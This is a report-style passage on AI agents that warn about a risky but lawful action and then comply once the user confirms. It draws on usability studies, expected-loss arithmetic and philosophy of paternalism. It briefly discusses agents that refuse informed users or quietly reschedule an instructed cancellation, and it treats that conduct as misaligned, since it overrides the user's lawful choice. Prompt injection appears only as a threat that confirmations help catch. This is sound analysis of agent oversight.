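# Warn, then comply: confirmation prompts in AI agents between obedience and refusal

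## What it means for an agent to warn and then comply

Warn-then-comply is one way for an AI agent to handle a lawful but risky request. The agent states the risk, asks the user whether to go on, and carries out the action if the user confirms. This is a middle course between complying without comment and refusing. Asking for approval is already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial or public use ask users to approve individual actions while the agent works.

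Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment, even actions as small as clicking a button on a web page. A chatbot that only answers questions can give bad advice, but a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent with access to someone's email can send a message itself. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which designers let an agent work without its user, which makes it a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every step therefore has little autonomy. They sort agents by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Warn-then-comply makes the user an approver for one action, whatever their role in the rest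 of the task.

### The courses open to the agent

Suppose a user has bought a new home insurance policy that starts on the 15th of the month. On the 8th the user tells an agent, which can reach their email and their insurance accounts, to cancel the old policy. Nothing about this is unlawful. But if the agent cancels today the house has no cover for seven days, and if a pipe bursts on the 11th the user pays for the damage. Both policies are in the inbox, so the agent has what it needs to spot the gap. It has five courses:

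- It can obey in silence. The agent cancels the policy and reports that it has done so.
- It can warn and proceed without waiting. The agent cancels, and mentions in the same message that the house has no cover until the 15th. The user learns of the risk too late to decide whether to take it, and can only look for temporary cover or ask the insurer to restore the old policy.
- It can warn and wait. The agent tells the user about the seven days, asks whether to cancel today anyway, and does nothing until it has an answer. If the answer is yes, it cancels today. This is warn-then-comply.
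- It can act in a way that the user can undo. The agent sets the cancellation to go out at midnight, say, and the user can call it off until then.
- It can refuse. The agent will not cancel before the 15th whatever the user answers, and a user who still wants to has to phone the insurer.

These can mix. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant proposes archiving them instead, so that the user can get them back, and asks whether that sounds good.

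An agent might also set the cancellation for the 15th without telling the user, assuming that any sensible person would want that. The user would then be mistaken about when their insurance ends. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the legal standard for human agents, who must follow all lawful instructions and act only within their authority. Quiet rescheduling violates both requirements, and refusal violates the first. Asking the user a question causes a delay but leaves the instruction in force.

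A confirmation prompt is any request for a yes or no before a particular action. In warn-then-comply, the prompt must also state the risk, which many confirmation prompts do not do. For example, a box with only an insurance policy number and the question "Cancel?" does not warn the user about a gap in cover. Prompts in coding agents often have this fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 31 cases, among 290 reports, in which the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

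The agent must also treat a yes as enough to proceed. If it argues after hearing yes, or asks a third time, it is moving toward refusal.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) separates objections that a user can override from refusals that a user cannot. On questions of safety, the distinction depends on who is in danger. The person giving an order should be able to insist if the danger falls on them, but not if it falls on others, such as the workers around an industrial robot, because the others have no way to consent. Web browsers instead use the certainty of the threat. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) explains that a browser shows an error page with no way past it when an attack is certain, and a warning the user can dismiss when there may be a false alarm.

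The insurance case shows why certainty is the poorer guide for an agent working on someone's own affairs. Even if the agent is quite certain that the gap exists, the user may not be making a mistake, since people take known risks for reasons of their own. Because the danger falls on the user, the rule of Slavkovik and colleagues allows the user to insist. But they want more than a click. The user should consent to liability when overriding the agent and, where an order breaks a norm, must also understand that it does. A similar condition seems right for the insurance policy, because a yes means little if the user hasn't understood that the house will be uninsured.

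### Three jobs that one prompt may do

The agent's question about the policy can serve three quite different purposes, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One purpose of a confirmation prompt is to catch the agent's own mistake. The agent may have opened the wrong insurance policy, such as a second one the user has on a flat they rent out. Or it may have read an email in which an attacker hid an instruction to cancel, a trick known as prompt injection. If the prompt shows the wrong policy, or a cancellation the user never asked for, they can say no.

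A warning can also catch a misunderstood instruction. The user wrote "switch me over to the new insurer", and the agent took this to mean cancelling the old policy today. Instructions nearly always leave room for such misunderstandings. *Governing AI Agents* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying what to sell, to whom, or how.

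The remaining job of a confirmation prompt is to warn the user about a risk in something they do want. Here the agent has opened the right policy and understood the instruction. The user did mean today, but may not have noticed that this leaves a week without cover.

In the cases of mistake and misunderstanding, the user knows something the agent doesn't, and the prompt lets the user correct the agent. When the prompt discloses a risk, the agent is informing the user instead. A user who faces a mistaken cancellation ought to say no, but a user who learns of the gap may say no or may prefer to save a week's premium and take the chance, and the prompt has served its purpose either way.

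Most of the evidence concerns mistakes and misunderstandings. Wang and colleagues treat approval as a way to judge whether an agent's action matches the user's intent, so there is nothing left to check when the user really wants a cancellation. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people oversee agents and repair their errors. People finished about 14% sooner when they had confirmations during the task than when they had them only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred having them during the task. The benefit came from finding the agent's errors early, and no participant had to learn that their own plan was risky.

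Product documents make much the same division. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on an agent that browses the web for its user, lists confirmations as a remedy for prompt injection and for the agent's mistakes, such as buying the wrong product. For harmful or disallowed requests, it lists training the model to refuse and, on sensitive sites, requiring the user to watch the agent. A lawful request that is risky mainly for the person making it fits neither category well.

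The dispute over paternalism is almost entirely about disclosing risks, since no one thinks it paternalistic for an agent to check that it has the right policy. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) raises the concern that an agent with a duty to act in the user's interest might refuse to give tips on the best vape because vaping is unhealthy. The paper argues that such an agent should advise the user and leave the decision to them. Developers' published rules are similar. OpenAI's allow a model to push back "while remaining respectful of the user's final decisions", and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) allows Anthropic's model to voice concern about a legal but dangerous activity so long as it respects that the choice belongs to the person.

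Evidence that prompts fail at one job generalizes well to the others. If people approve prompts without reading them, for example, the prompts fail at all three jobs. Evidence of success generalizes less well, because a prompt could do very well at one job and badly at another. Users can notice at a glance that the agent has opened the wrong policy, but deciding whether a week without insurance matters takes some thought about how likely a burst pipe is and what it would cost.

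### What the measures count

Studies of warnings and prompts report different rates, and the same behaviour can look reassuring by one rate and alarming by another. In the invented example below, two users each answer 1,000 prompts from an agent, all with warnings. Of the 1,000 actions, 980 would be harmless and 20 would do harm that the user does not want.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
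| Harmless actions approved | 968 | 951 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 12 | 29 |
| Harmful actions approved | 2 | 19 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 18 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |
| Catch rate | 18 of 20 (90%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

The approval rate is the share of an agent's confirmation prompts that users accept, whether or not the action was safe. Click-through rate, a term from browser research, is the share of warnings after which the user goes ahead anyway. Since every prompt in this example carries a warning, both rates are 97%. Adherence is the share of warnings after which the user does what the warning advises, here the remaining 3%. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unwanted actions that people stop when prompted. It is the only one of these rates that differs between the two users.

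So a 97% approval rate may not be a problem. If 20 of 1,000 actions were harmful, a flawless user who stopped only those 20 would have approved 98%. A high approval rate shows poor oversight only when harmful actions are common. Users can't catch more harmful actions than the total number of actions they stop, so if *a* is the approval rate and *h* the share of actions that are harmful, the catch rate (the share of harmful actions stopped) is at most (1 − *a*)/*h*. With 300 harmful actions among the 1,000, a 97% approval rate would mean a catch rate of 10% at best. With 20, any catch rate would be possible.

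In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. It takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether users are approving by reflex. Measuring how often people catch harmful actions requires knowing which actions are harmful. Anthropic did this by planting a dangerous command in front of paid testers, who stopped it 13.6% of the time.

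A false alarm is a warning about an action that would have done no harm. In the table, 980 of the 1,000 warnings are false alarms, which affects what a good click-through rate would be. Akhawe and Felt note that browser malware warnings are nearly always right, so their ideal click-through rate is close to zero. Warnings about a website's security certificate are often wrong, and Akhawe and Felt describe two views of how these should work. On one view, the warning should turn everyone back, so that site owners have a reason to fix their certificates. On the other, it should give users enough information to heed the true warnings and dismiss the false ones, so the ideal rate for false alarms is 100%.

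The term "false alarm" fits the insurance case awkwardly. Most houses get through most weeks without a burst pipe, so most warnings about a seven-day gap in coverage would count as false alarms if judged by what happened afterwards, even though each warning was true. It makes more sense to judge such warnings by whether they described the risk correctly.

False alarms are also thought to cause habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both name a form of habituation as a core weakness of confirmation prompts, in which users get used to the prompts and approve without looking. In data like the table's, habituation would appear as a lower catch rate in the last few hundred prompts than in the first few hundred, with the mix of actions unchanged. A rising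 approval rate would not be enough to show habituation, because users also approve more actions when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

None of these rates measures very well whether a prompt has disclosed a risk. Akhawe and Felt point out that a person who clicks through a warning may have ignored it or may have made an informed decision to proceed. If the user reads about the seven days, thinks it over and cancels anyway, and a pipe then bursts, a researcher who counts harmful actions will record a miss, even though the prompt served its purpose of informing the user. To distinguish that case from careless clicking, the researcher would have to find out whether the user understood the risk when they said yes.

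The question is for which actions asking first protects people better than complying silently and restricts their freedom less than refusing. The comparison with silent compliance depends on how much harm the prompts prevent and how much they interrupt people. The comparison with refusal depends on how many of the people who say yes had good reason to, which an approval rate does not measure.

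## The moral argument for warning an adult instead of stopping them

The case for letting people insist on a risky choice goes back to a passage in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) about someone about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, Mill thinks a public officer or anyone else may seize them and turn them back. This takes away no real liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the person "does not desire to fall into the river". But when there is a danger of harm and no certainty, only the person crossing can judge whether their reason is good enough, so others should warn them and let them go. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

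He treats poison similarly. The law may make sellers label the bottle, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. It should not make every buyer get a doctor's certificate, which would always cost money and would sometimes prevent people with a legitimate use for the drug from getting it.

Mill was writing about what society may forbid, and the person on his bridge walks across unaided. A user wants an AI agent to act for them, so the argument for warn-then-comply needs one more premise than Mill's. In full it runs:

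1. The danger falls only on the person who is choosing.
2. It is a danger and not a certainty, and whether to run it depends on how much the person wants the result, which they know best.
3. The person is fit to judge.
4. The person knows about the danger.
5. If all of that is true, nobody should stop the person for their own good.
6. Doing something risky for a person at their own informed request wrongs them no more than letting them do it themselves.

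An agent that isn't sure whether the user knows about a danger should therefore warn them, and may then do what they decide.

A confirmation prompt is meant to make the fourth premise true by telling the user about the danger. It may also help make the user fit to judge, since having to stop and answer gives them a moment to think. It can't change who is in danger, and the agent has to work that out before it asks.

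The home insurance case meets the conditions quite well. The danger is to the user alone and is far from certain, and the only thing they may not know is the new policy's start date, which the agent can tell them in a sentence. Mill allowed force where there was no time for a warning, but an agent that hasn't cancelled anything yet can give the warning and wait.

Suppose instead that the user is a landlord and the policy covers a tenant's furniture and clothes. The landlord told the tenant about this cover when they moved in, but cancelling it is still lawful. If a pipe bursts on the 11th, the tenant bears the loss, so the argument fails at its first premise, however clearly the landlord says yes.

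### Soft and hard paternalism

In *Harm to Self*, Joel Feinberg (1986) distinguishes two kinds of paternalist. The soft paternalist stops people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially less than voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. The hard paternalist also stops competent adults from acting on fully voluntary choices, for their own good. Feinberg thinks it is misleading to call the soft version paternalism, since its aim is to carry out the person's real choice.

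In one of his examples, B agrees while drunk to a dangerous proposal from A. The soft paternalist may delay the deal overnight. If B agrees again in the morning, sober and fully informed, the soft paternalist must allow it. Anyone who still wants to block it for B's sake is a hard paternalist.

Warn-then-comply is a small-scale version of that overnight delay. Refusing no matter how the user answers is hard paternalism if the reason is the user's own good, and so is quietly moving the cancellation to the 15th. Refusing in order to protect the tenant's furniture isn't paternalism of either kind.

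Feinberg also explains why the agent may pause before it knows whether this user has made a mistake. People who put arsenic on their eggs or walk across an unsafe bridge usually do so by mistake, so an onlooker should assume a mistake until there is reason to think otherwise. The same is presumably true of gaps in home insurance, since few people plan them. But Feinberg would not make the person prove that they are calm and competent. Likewise, the agent can ask whether the user knows about the gap without demanding a reason for wanting it.

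The amount of checking should depend on the stakes. If A sees B about to spread cherry jam on toast in the belief that it is strawberry, A may mention it but has no right to stop B. If B is pouring arsenic on the eggs, A must step in and find out whether B knows it is arsenic. Feinberg requires a choice to be more fully voluntary as the harm becomes more likely, more serious and harder to reverse.

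Feinberg lists five things that make a risk reasonable or unreasonable: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the act is to achieve the person's goal, how much that goal matters to them, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. An outsider can help with all of these except how much the goal matters. The list is therefore a fair guide to what the agent should write, which here includes the dates of the gap in coverage, who would pay for any damage, and the safer option of waiting and paying one more week's premium. The message should include that option because a person who doesn't know about it has chosen the dangerous one less voluntarily. If they hear about it and still want to cancel today, Feinberg's soft paternalist lets them, even if they can't explain why.

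### A yes as evidence of consent

One objection is that a click is weak evidence of an informed choice. Mill saw a version of this problem. Contracts often need signatures and witnesses to be enforceable, so that there is evidence both sides agreed if a dispute arises later. He borrows Jeremy Bentham's term for this, "preappointed evidence", and suggests that sellers of poisons similarly keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the purpose the buyer gave. Unlike the label, which was for the buyer's own safety, the register was meant to deter poisoners.

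A confirmation prompt has to warn the user, as a label does, and record their agreement, as a register does. It can record agreement even when the warning has failed, because a log of clicks looks the same whether or not the user read the sentence above the button. A witness to a signature can at least see whether the person signing is drunk. Even reading the warning may not be enough. Feinberg imagines someone who knows that heroin is addictive, but only with a "dim cognitive awareness", and suggests that talking to advanced addicts first might help them.

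The evidence of consent need only be good enough for the risk. If cancelling a policy would leave a user without home insurance for a week, a specific question and a plain yes are usually enough, because harm is unlikely and money can repair most of it. Before deleting the only copy of a user's photographs, an agent might ask the user to type the folder's name. In the insurance case, the user's original request to cancel is also evidence of consent. Feinberg distinguishes this strong sense of consent, where the person at risk makes the request, from going along with someone else's proposal. If the agent suggested the cancellation, it should get better evidence than a quick click.

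People disagree about whether an unread warning counts. Feinberg reports the philosopher Richard Arneson's view that if the bridge carried a plain sign saying "unsafe", nobody would have grounds to stop a person from crossing, even briefly. On this view, people who ignore the sign have made their own mistake. That may settle who is to blame for the harm, but an unread warning protects the user no better than silent compliance. A developer who knows that most users skip the warning can't claim much credit for showing it.

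Better evidence of the landlord's consent does nothing for the tenant. Even a signed and witnessed yes would come from the wrong person.

### When a warning becomes an insult

Warnings can be disrespectful too. Nicolas Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, argues that paternalism is objectionable because it expresses the view that the helper knows better than the other person about that person's own affairs. Cornell holds that merely giving information can express this, and suggests that doubters try politely telling everyone in a McDonald's queue about the nutritional content of their meals. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, also argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their judgment, conveys that distrust and intrudes on their affairs.

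Repetition makes this worse. Cornell thinks an isolated intervention can seem benign when the rest of a relationship shows respect, but constant disrespect is objectionable even if it never forces anyone to do anything. An agent that warned at every step could therefore be more insulting than one that refused once, and its interruptions would also take up the user's time.

But the insult depends on context, as Cornell insists, and often on whether the person already knows. People in the queue at McDonald's mostly know that the food is fattening, so telling them implies that they are foolish. A user who hasn't compared the dates in two emails learns something new from a warning, and anyone might have missed it. Mill's remark about the buyer of poison has the same limit, because people who already know of a danger may well wish not to hear about it again. If the user writes "I know there's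 a week's gap, cancel today", a prompt about the gap can only express doubt about their judgment.

This supports warning the user once about each risk, without advising whether the choice is wise, and not warning about risks the user has already accepted. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that persuasion can wrong people, but argues that the wrong lies in going against their will. This suggests a simpler test, by which an agent should not warn about losses under £50 if the user has switched those warnings off.

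The landlord has less reason to complain, because Cornell's account concerns matters normally within a person's own control, and the tenant's furniture isn't one of them. A reminder about the furniture doesn't imply that the landlord can't run their own life.

### Declining to help

Refusal need not be paternalistic either. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defines paternalism partly by why a person acts: they substitute their judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to control, because they think their own judgment is better. *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability* (Spector, 2006) describes and criticises her view. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a person won't buy cigarettes for a smoker. If they refuse because they don't want to contribute to someone's addiction or illness, they are deciding about their own conduct, and Shiffrin sees nothing paternalistic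 in that. Their reason holds even if someone else will buy the smoker cigarettes.

She also describes two refusals that look the same from outside. A and B ask C to help with a deal that C thinks unfair to B, though B has agreed to it. C's refusal is paternalistic if C is trying to protect B, but not if C refuses because helping would make C a party to exploitation. A developer could try to defend an agent that won't cancel the insurance on the second ground, arguing that the user is free to go uninsured, but without the developer's help.

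Spector replies that B's consent may clear C of responsibility, even if A is still doing something wrong. Shiffrin is mainly interested in judges who refuse to enforce unfair contracts, and Spector argues that once the parties' consent has cleared a judge of responsibility, the judge should return to the ordinary duty of enforcing contracts. An agent acting for a user is more like the judge than the smoker's friend because, unlike a friend running an errand, a human agent has a standing duty to follow lawful instructions. If AI agents should meet the same standard, the user's informed consent removes the reason for making an exception to that duty.

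Also, nobody in the insurance case gains unfairly at the user's expense, so the only reason to object to helping is that the user may lose money. It is hard to object for that reason without judging that the user shouldn't take the risk, so a developer who refuses because of it is probably protecting the user after all. Shiffrin's argument works better as a defence of limits that a company announces beforehand, such as not handling insurance at all.

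It works even better in the tenant's case. The landlord wants help exposing the tenant to a loss, and the tenant, unlike B, hasn't agreed to anything. Spector's reply depends on consent, so it can't help the landlord.

### Danger to other people

The remaining objection is that a user's consent doesn't cover harm to anyone else, and Slavkovik and colleagues set the same limit. The first premise already allows for this. Mill lets people settle between themselves only what concerns nobody else, and he notes that the law doesn't hold them to agreements that violate the rights of third parties. Feinberg relies on the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which holds that a person suffers no wrong from what they consent to and so applies only to the person who consents.

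It is harder to say which effects on other people should count, because almost anything a person does may set someone else back. An agent that helps its user win a job leaves the other applicants worse off. Mill says the losers of such contests have no right to protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Feinberg's harm principle likewise counts a setback to someone's interests only if it also wrongs them. Neither writer would ask an agent to refuse whenever anyone else might lose something, which would make it useless.

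The tenant does have a complaint, because the landlord told them their belongings were insured, and they may not have bought their own policy as a result. Mill holds that someone who encourages another person to rely on their conduct takes on new obligations. So the agent should not cancel today merely because the landlord confirms. It can offer to write to the tenant first, or to cancel on the 15th. If the tenant buys a week's cover or doesn't mind going without, the objection no longer applies. The landlord may say that the tenant has already agreed. The agent usually can't check this, and how far it should trust the landlord depends on how much the tenant could lose.

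### Conly's case for stopping people

Some philosophers deny that others should leave an informed adult alone. In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly (2013) imagines sitting next to someone who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She tells them what it is, but they don't believe her, so she grabs their arm. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are essentially the same, because people want to be healthy and solvent but errors of reasoning keep them from it. Telling them the facts often fails. About 20% of American adults smoked when she was writing, long after public campaigns had explained the dangers. She also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between informed and uninformed choices, since people spend most of their lives only half aware of the relevant facts. Instead of applying Feinberg's test, she would weigh the benefits of intervening against the harms, including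 people's resentment, and intervene when this helps people reach their own goals.

This makes a strong case for refusing to cancel the policy. The user has just bought home insurance, so they evidently want it. Cancelling would save them a week's premium but could leave them to pay for a flooded ground floor, a loss people are bad at imagining. If the agent refused, they would have to phone the insurer. If warnings work as badly as Conly thinks, an agent that warns and complies will let many people make a mistake that it could have prevented with little inconvenience to them.

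Her argument supports an agent's refusal less than it first appears to, because she is defending laws passed by an elected government, and expressly prefers them to individuals interfering with one another. A software company has no electoral mandate. Her own standard doesn't clearly favour refusal here either. Insurers have to charge more than they expect to pay out, so people who skip a week of cover save a little money on average. Suppose the week costs £8 and the only risk is a burst pipe, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing £20,000 of damage. The expected loss is £2. A user with large savings is better off cancelling, while a user whom a £20,000 bill would ruin is better off paying the £8. The agent may not know which kind of user it has, and asking is a good way to find out.

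Conly is right about the antifreeze, though, and Feinberg would agree with her. The drinker has a fact wrong, so they aren't accepting a risk. Feinberg discusses a patient who wants a harmful drug and tells his doctor it is harmless. Feinberg would back the doctor on a purely medical question, since the patient hasn't chosen to take something that will hurt him.

A user might likewise answer the agent's warning with "No, the new policy starts today, go ahead." This user has approved the cancellation but hasn't accepted a week's gap. The agent should quote the start date and ask once more, because the user hasn't understood the warning. If the user then says "fine, cancel anyway", Mill's argument applies. If they still insist on the wrong date, a soft paternalist could justify holding off for longer, but only if the likely loss is grave or permanent. Mill's limit on harm to others already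 protects the tenant without Conly's argument.

### What the argument needs from the facts

The moral argument works only if users have read and understood the warning before they say yes. They need to know what the agent is about to do, what could go wrong, and whether there is a safer way. The warning doesn't have to change their minds. However, there is a good deal of evidence that people approve these prompts without reading them.

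Suppose that 100 users confirm that they want to cancel today. If 90 of them understood that the house would be uninsured, an agent that refused them all would override 90 informed decisions to save ten people from an oversight. If only ten understood, the prompt helped the other 90 no more than silent compliance would have. A soft paternalist would then have reason to look for a better check, such as a clearer sentence or a question that nobody can answer by reflex. Conly's case for refusal would become hard to resist only if those checks also failed.

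## When asking is worth the interruption

Whether a prompt is worth showing depends on how many people read it, how often the action goes wrong, and how much harm a mistake would do. One way to compare an agent's options is to write down the expected loss of each, meaning the loss averaged over many similar requests.

Suppose an agent is about to delete an old folder at its user's request. The sums need eight quantities:

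- *p* is the chance that the user would cancel the action if they understood it, whether because the agent has the wrong folder, because it misread the instruction, or because the user hasn't noticed a risk.
- *L* is the user's loss if such an action goes through, and *B* is the benefit of an action they do want.
- *h* is the catch rate. (The earlier formula for approval rates used *h* for the share of actions that are harmful.)
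- *f* is the chance that the user, when asked, drops an action they would have wanted.
- *c* is the cost of one prompt in time and attention.
- *r* is the chance that the user notices an unwanted action and reverses it in time, and *k* is the cost of reversing it.

Silently carrying out an unwanted action causes the user a loss *L*, and refusing a wanted one loses its benefit *B*. Asking always imposes the burden of an interruption, *c*. The user also loses *L* if they approve an unwanted action and *B* if they reject a wanted one. With undo, the user spends effort *k* on each mistake they reverse and loses *L* on each one they don't. *L* excludes harm to other people, which the user's consent can't cover, and harm from risks the user understood and chose to run.

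The figures below are illustrative: *L* = £1,000, *B* = £20, *f* = 0.01, *c* = £0.10, *r* = 0.8 and *k* = £5. The exception is the catch rate, *h* = 0.136, which was measured among the paid testers in the experiment that Anthropic reported.

| Course | Expected loss | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | *pL* | £1.00 | £10.00 | £50.00 |
| Refuse | (1 − *p*)*B* | £19.98 | £19.80 | £19.00 |
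| Ask | *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB* | £1.16 | £8.94 | £43.49 |
| Allow undo | *p*[*rk* + (1 − *r*)*L*] | £0.20 | £2.04 | £10.20 |

In the middle column, the user would cancel one deletion in 100. Asking costs £8.94, of which £8.64 comes from unwanted deletions that the user approves anyway. The prompt performs poorly, but not asking would cost £10. Asking is better whenever the harm it prevents, *hpL*, is greater than the cost of the interruption plus the good actions lost, *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*. Here that cost is about £0.30 and *pL* is £10, so a catch rate of only 3% is enough. If *p* falls to 0.001, the prompt costs the same but there is a tenth as much harm to prevent, so the catch rate has to exceed 30%, well above the testers' 13.6%.

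At *p* = 0.05 the agent would do better to refuse than to ask, because inattentive users would approve too many bad deletions. This is Conly's argument in numbers. It can apply to the home insurance case too. Suppose half the users who ask to cancel a week early would change their minds on learning of the gap, and would count going uninsured as a £12 mistake, while the other half gain £6 on average by skipping the week. Silence then costs £6 per request and refusal £3. With the same *c* and *f* as before, asking beats refusal only if the catch rate is above about 52%. (The sums put no price on being overruled about one's own affairs. Anyone who thinks that is a wrong in itself should add something to the cost of refusal.)

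Undo performs best in every column, and at *p* = 0.01 it would do better than asking even if users reversed only 11% of the unwanted deletions. But when nobody can reverse the action, *r* is zero and undo performs the same as silence. Which actions can be reversed is covered in a later section.

### Acting, asking and holding back

The idea that a program should ask only when it is moderately unsure is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) developed it for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

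Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of acting is the utility of a wanted action times the probability that the user wants it, plus the utility of an unwanted action times the probability that they don't. The expected utilities of doing nothing and of asking are calculated the same way. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted one without asking, so it tends to have the highest expected utility when the probability that the user wants the action is between two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

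The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar window is more of a nuisance, so the program should require more confidence before opening one. If the user is in a rush, failing to help does more harm, so it should require less. LookOut let users set both thresholds. It delayed its offers while people read, and waited longer for longer messages. If nobody answered a question, it apologised and disappeared without taking any action.

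If undo is unavailable, the folder also has two thresholds. With a catch rate of 13.6%, asking is best when *p* is between about 0.2% and 2.2%. Below that range the agent should delete without asking, and above it the agent should refuse. With a catch rate of 90%, the range is about 0.03% to 16%. If users catch fewer than about 1.5% of unwanted deletions, asking isn't best at any value of *p*. The range shrinks and eventually disappears because the more often people say yes by reflex, the closer asking comes to simply acting. Horvitz's graph has the same property, although his paper doesn't discuss it.

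Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply similar reasoning to agents built on language models. Their agent estimates how likely each possible meaning of a request is. For each question it might ask, it calculates how much the possible answers would improve its choice, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the largest net gain, or acts if no question has one. The usual alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed level, which ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested both methods on a guessing game in which identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. Across this and two other tasks, booking flights and shopping online, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

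Their agent predicts a user's answer from what the user wants. This is reasonable for a question like "which size?" but much less so for "delete this folder?", where people may say yes regardless of what they want. At *p* = 0.01, the question about the folder would be worth £10, before subtracting the cost of asking, if the user always answered correctly. With the testers' catch rate, it is worth £1.16. An agent that assumed perfect answers would overvalue its prompts more than eightfold and ask far too often.

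### What a prompt really costs

Ten pence is a guess at the value of the seconds a click takes, and the true figure varies from prompt to prompt. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores the effort of each question as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if it wasn't worth asking. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asks a customer who has only one order to confirm which order they mean. When human judges compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which had taken more effort.

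Zhang and colleagues then limited eight language models to between one and three questions per task in customer service and shopping. The demand on users' attention fell by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the task score they had earned with unlimited questions, so many of the questions added little. However, another language model simulated the users, and it couldn't become bored as real users might. The limit also exempted confirmations that the shop's or airline's rules required. The experiment is good evidence for cutting unnecessary questions, but it doesn't show that an agent can safely drop the prompt before a purchase or a cancellation.

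The burden of an interruption also depends on what else is waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. The model assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, the time they take to answer, and the delay to each task. No rule that looks at each agent on its own is optimal, because answering one agent keeps another waiting. The paper's method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, cut the total penalty by 18–31% on average against three simpler rules in simulations. The paper also reports that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since it can carry on while it waits. For warnings, this suggests that an agent that has to clear a folder at the end of a job could ask about it at the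 start. The model assumes that every answer is correct, so it can't be used to estimate how many prompts a person can take before their answers get worse.

That effect could easily be the largest cost. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. For the folder at *p* = 0.01, a prompt with a 17% catch rate saves £1.40 compared with not asking, net of its own cost, while one with a 5% catch rate saves £0.20. For a safer deletion, with *p* = 0.005, asking is worth it only if the catch rate is above 6%, so the same prompt would be worth showing early in the session but not after 50 others.

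If the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. That costs about £0.024 for every later prompt like the one about the folder, or £1.20 if 50 more are to come. The click itself costs £0.10, so a needless prompt at the start of a session would do twelve times as much harm by weakening later prompts as by interrupting the user. This is a rough estimate. It assumes that the prompts cause the decline, rather than tiredness or the length of the session, and real declines are unlikely to be so steady. But even if the click cost several times more than £0.10, it would still be the smaller harm.

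Whoever adds a prompt bears almost none of this burden. Böhme and Grossklags, in *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), treat users' attention to security as a scarce public good and argue that designers should ration their requests for it as well as improve how each request looks. By the same logic, an agent's developer should take into account that even a harmless-looking "Shall I go ahead?" leaves users with less attention for every serious warning that follows.

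### When ignoring a warning is rational

People may skip warnings because reading them isn't worth the effort. If so, the agent may be able to change the catch rate, which this report has so far treated as fixed. Herley (2009) argues this about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than the harm it prevents, which is the reduction in the chance of harm times the size of the harm. Everyone who follows the advice makes the effort every day, but only the few who would have become victims benefit.

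Herley's best example is phishing, in which criminals set up copies of real websites to steal passwords. He takes an estimate that 0.37% of users fall for it each year and supposes that each victim spends ten hours recovering. Averaged over all users, that is 2.22 minutes per person per year. Checking web addresses for just one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year. Even if the checking worked perfectly, it would take 164 times as much time as phishing does.

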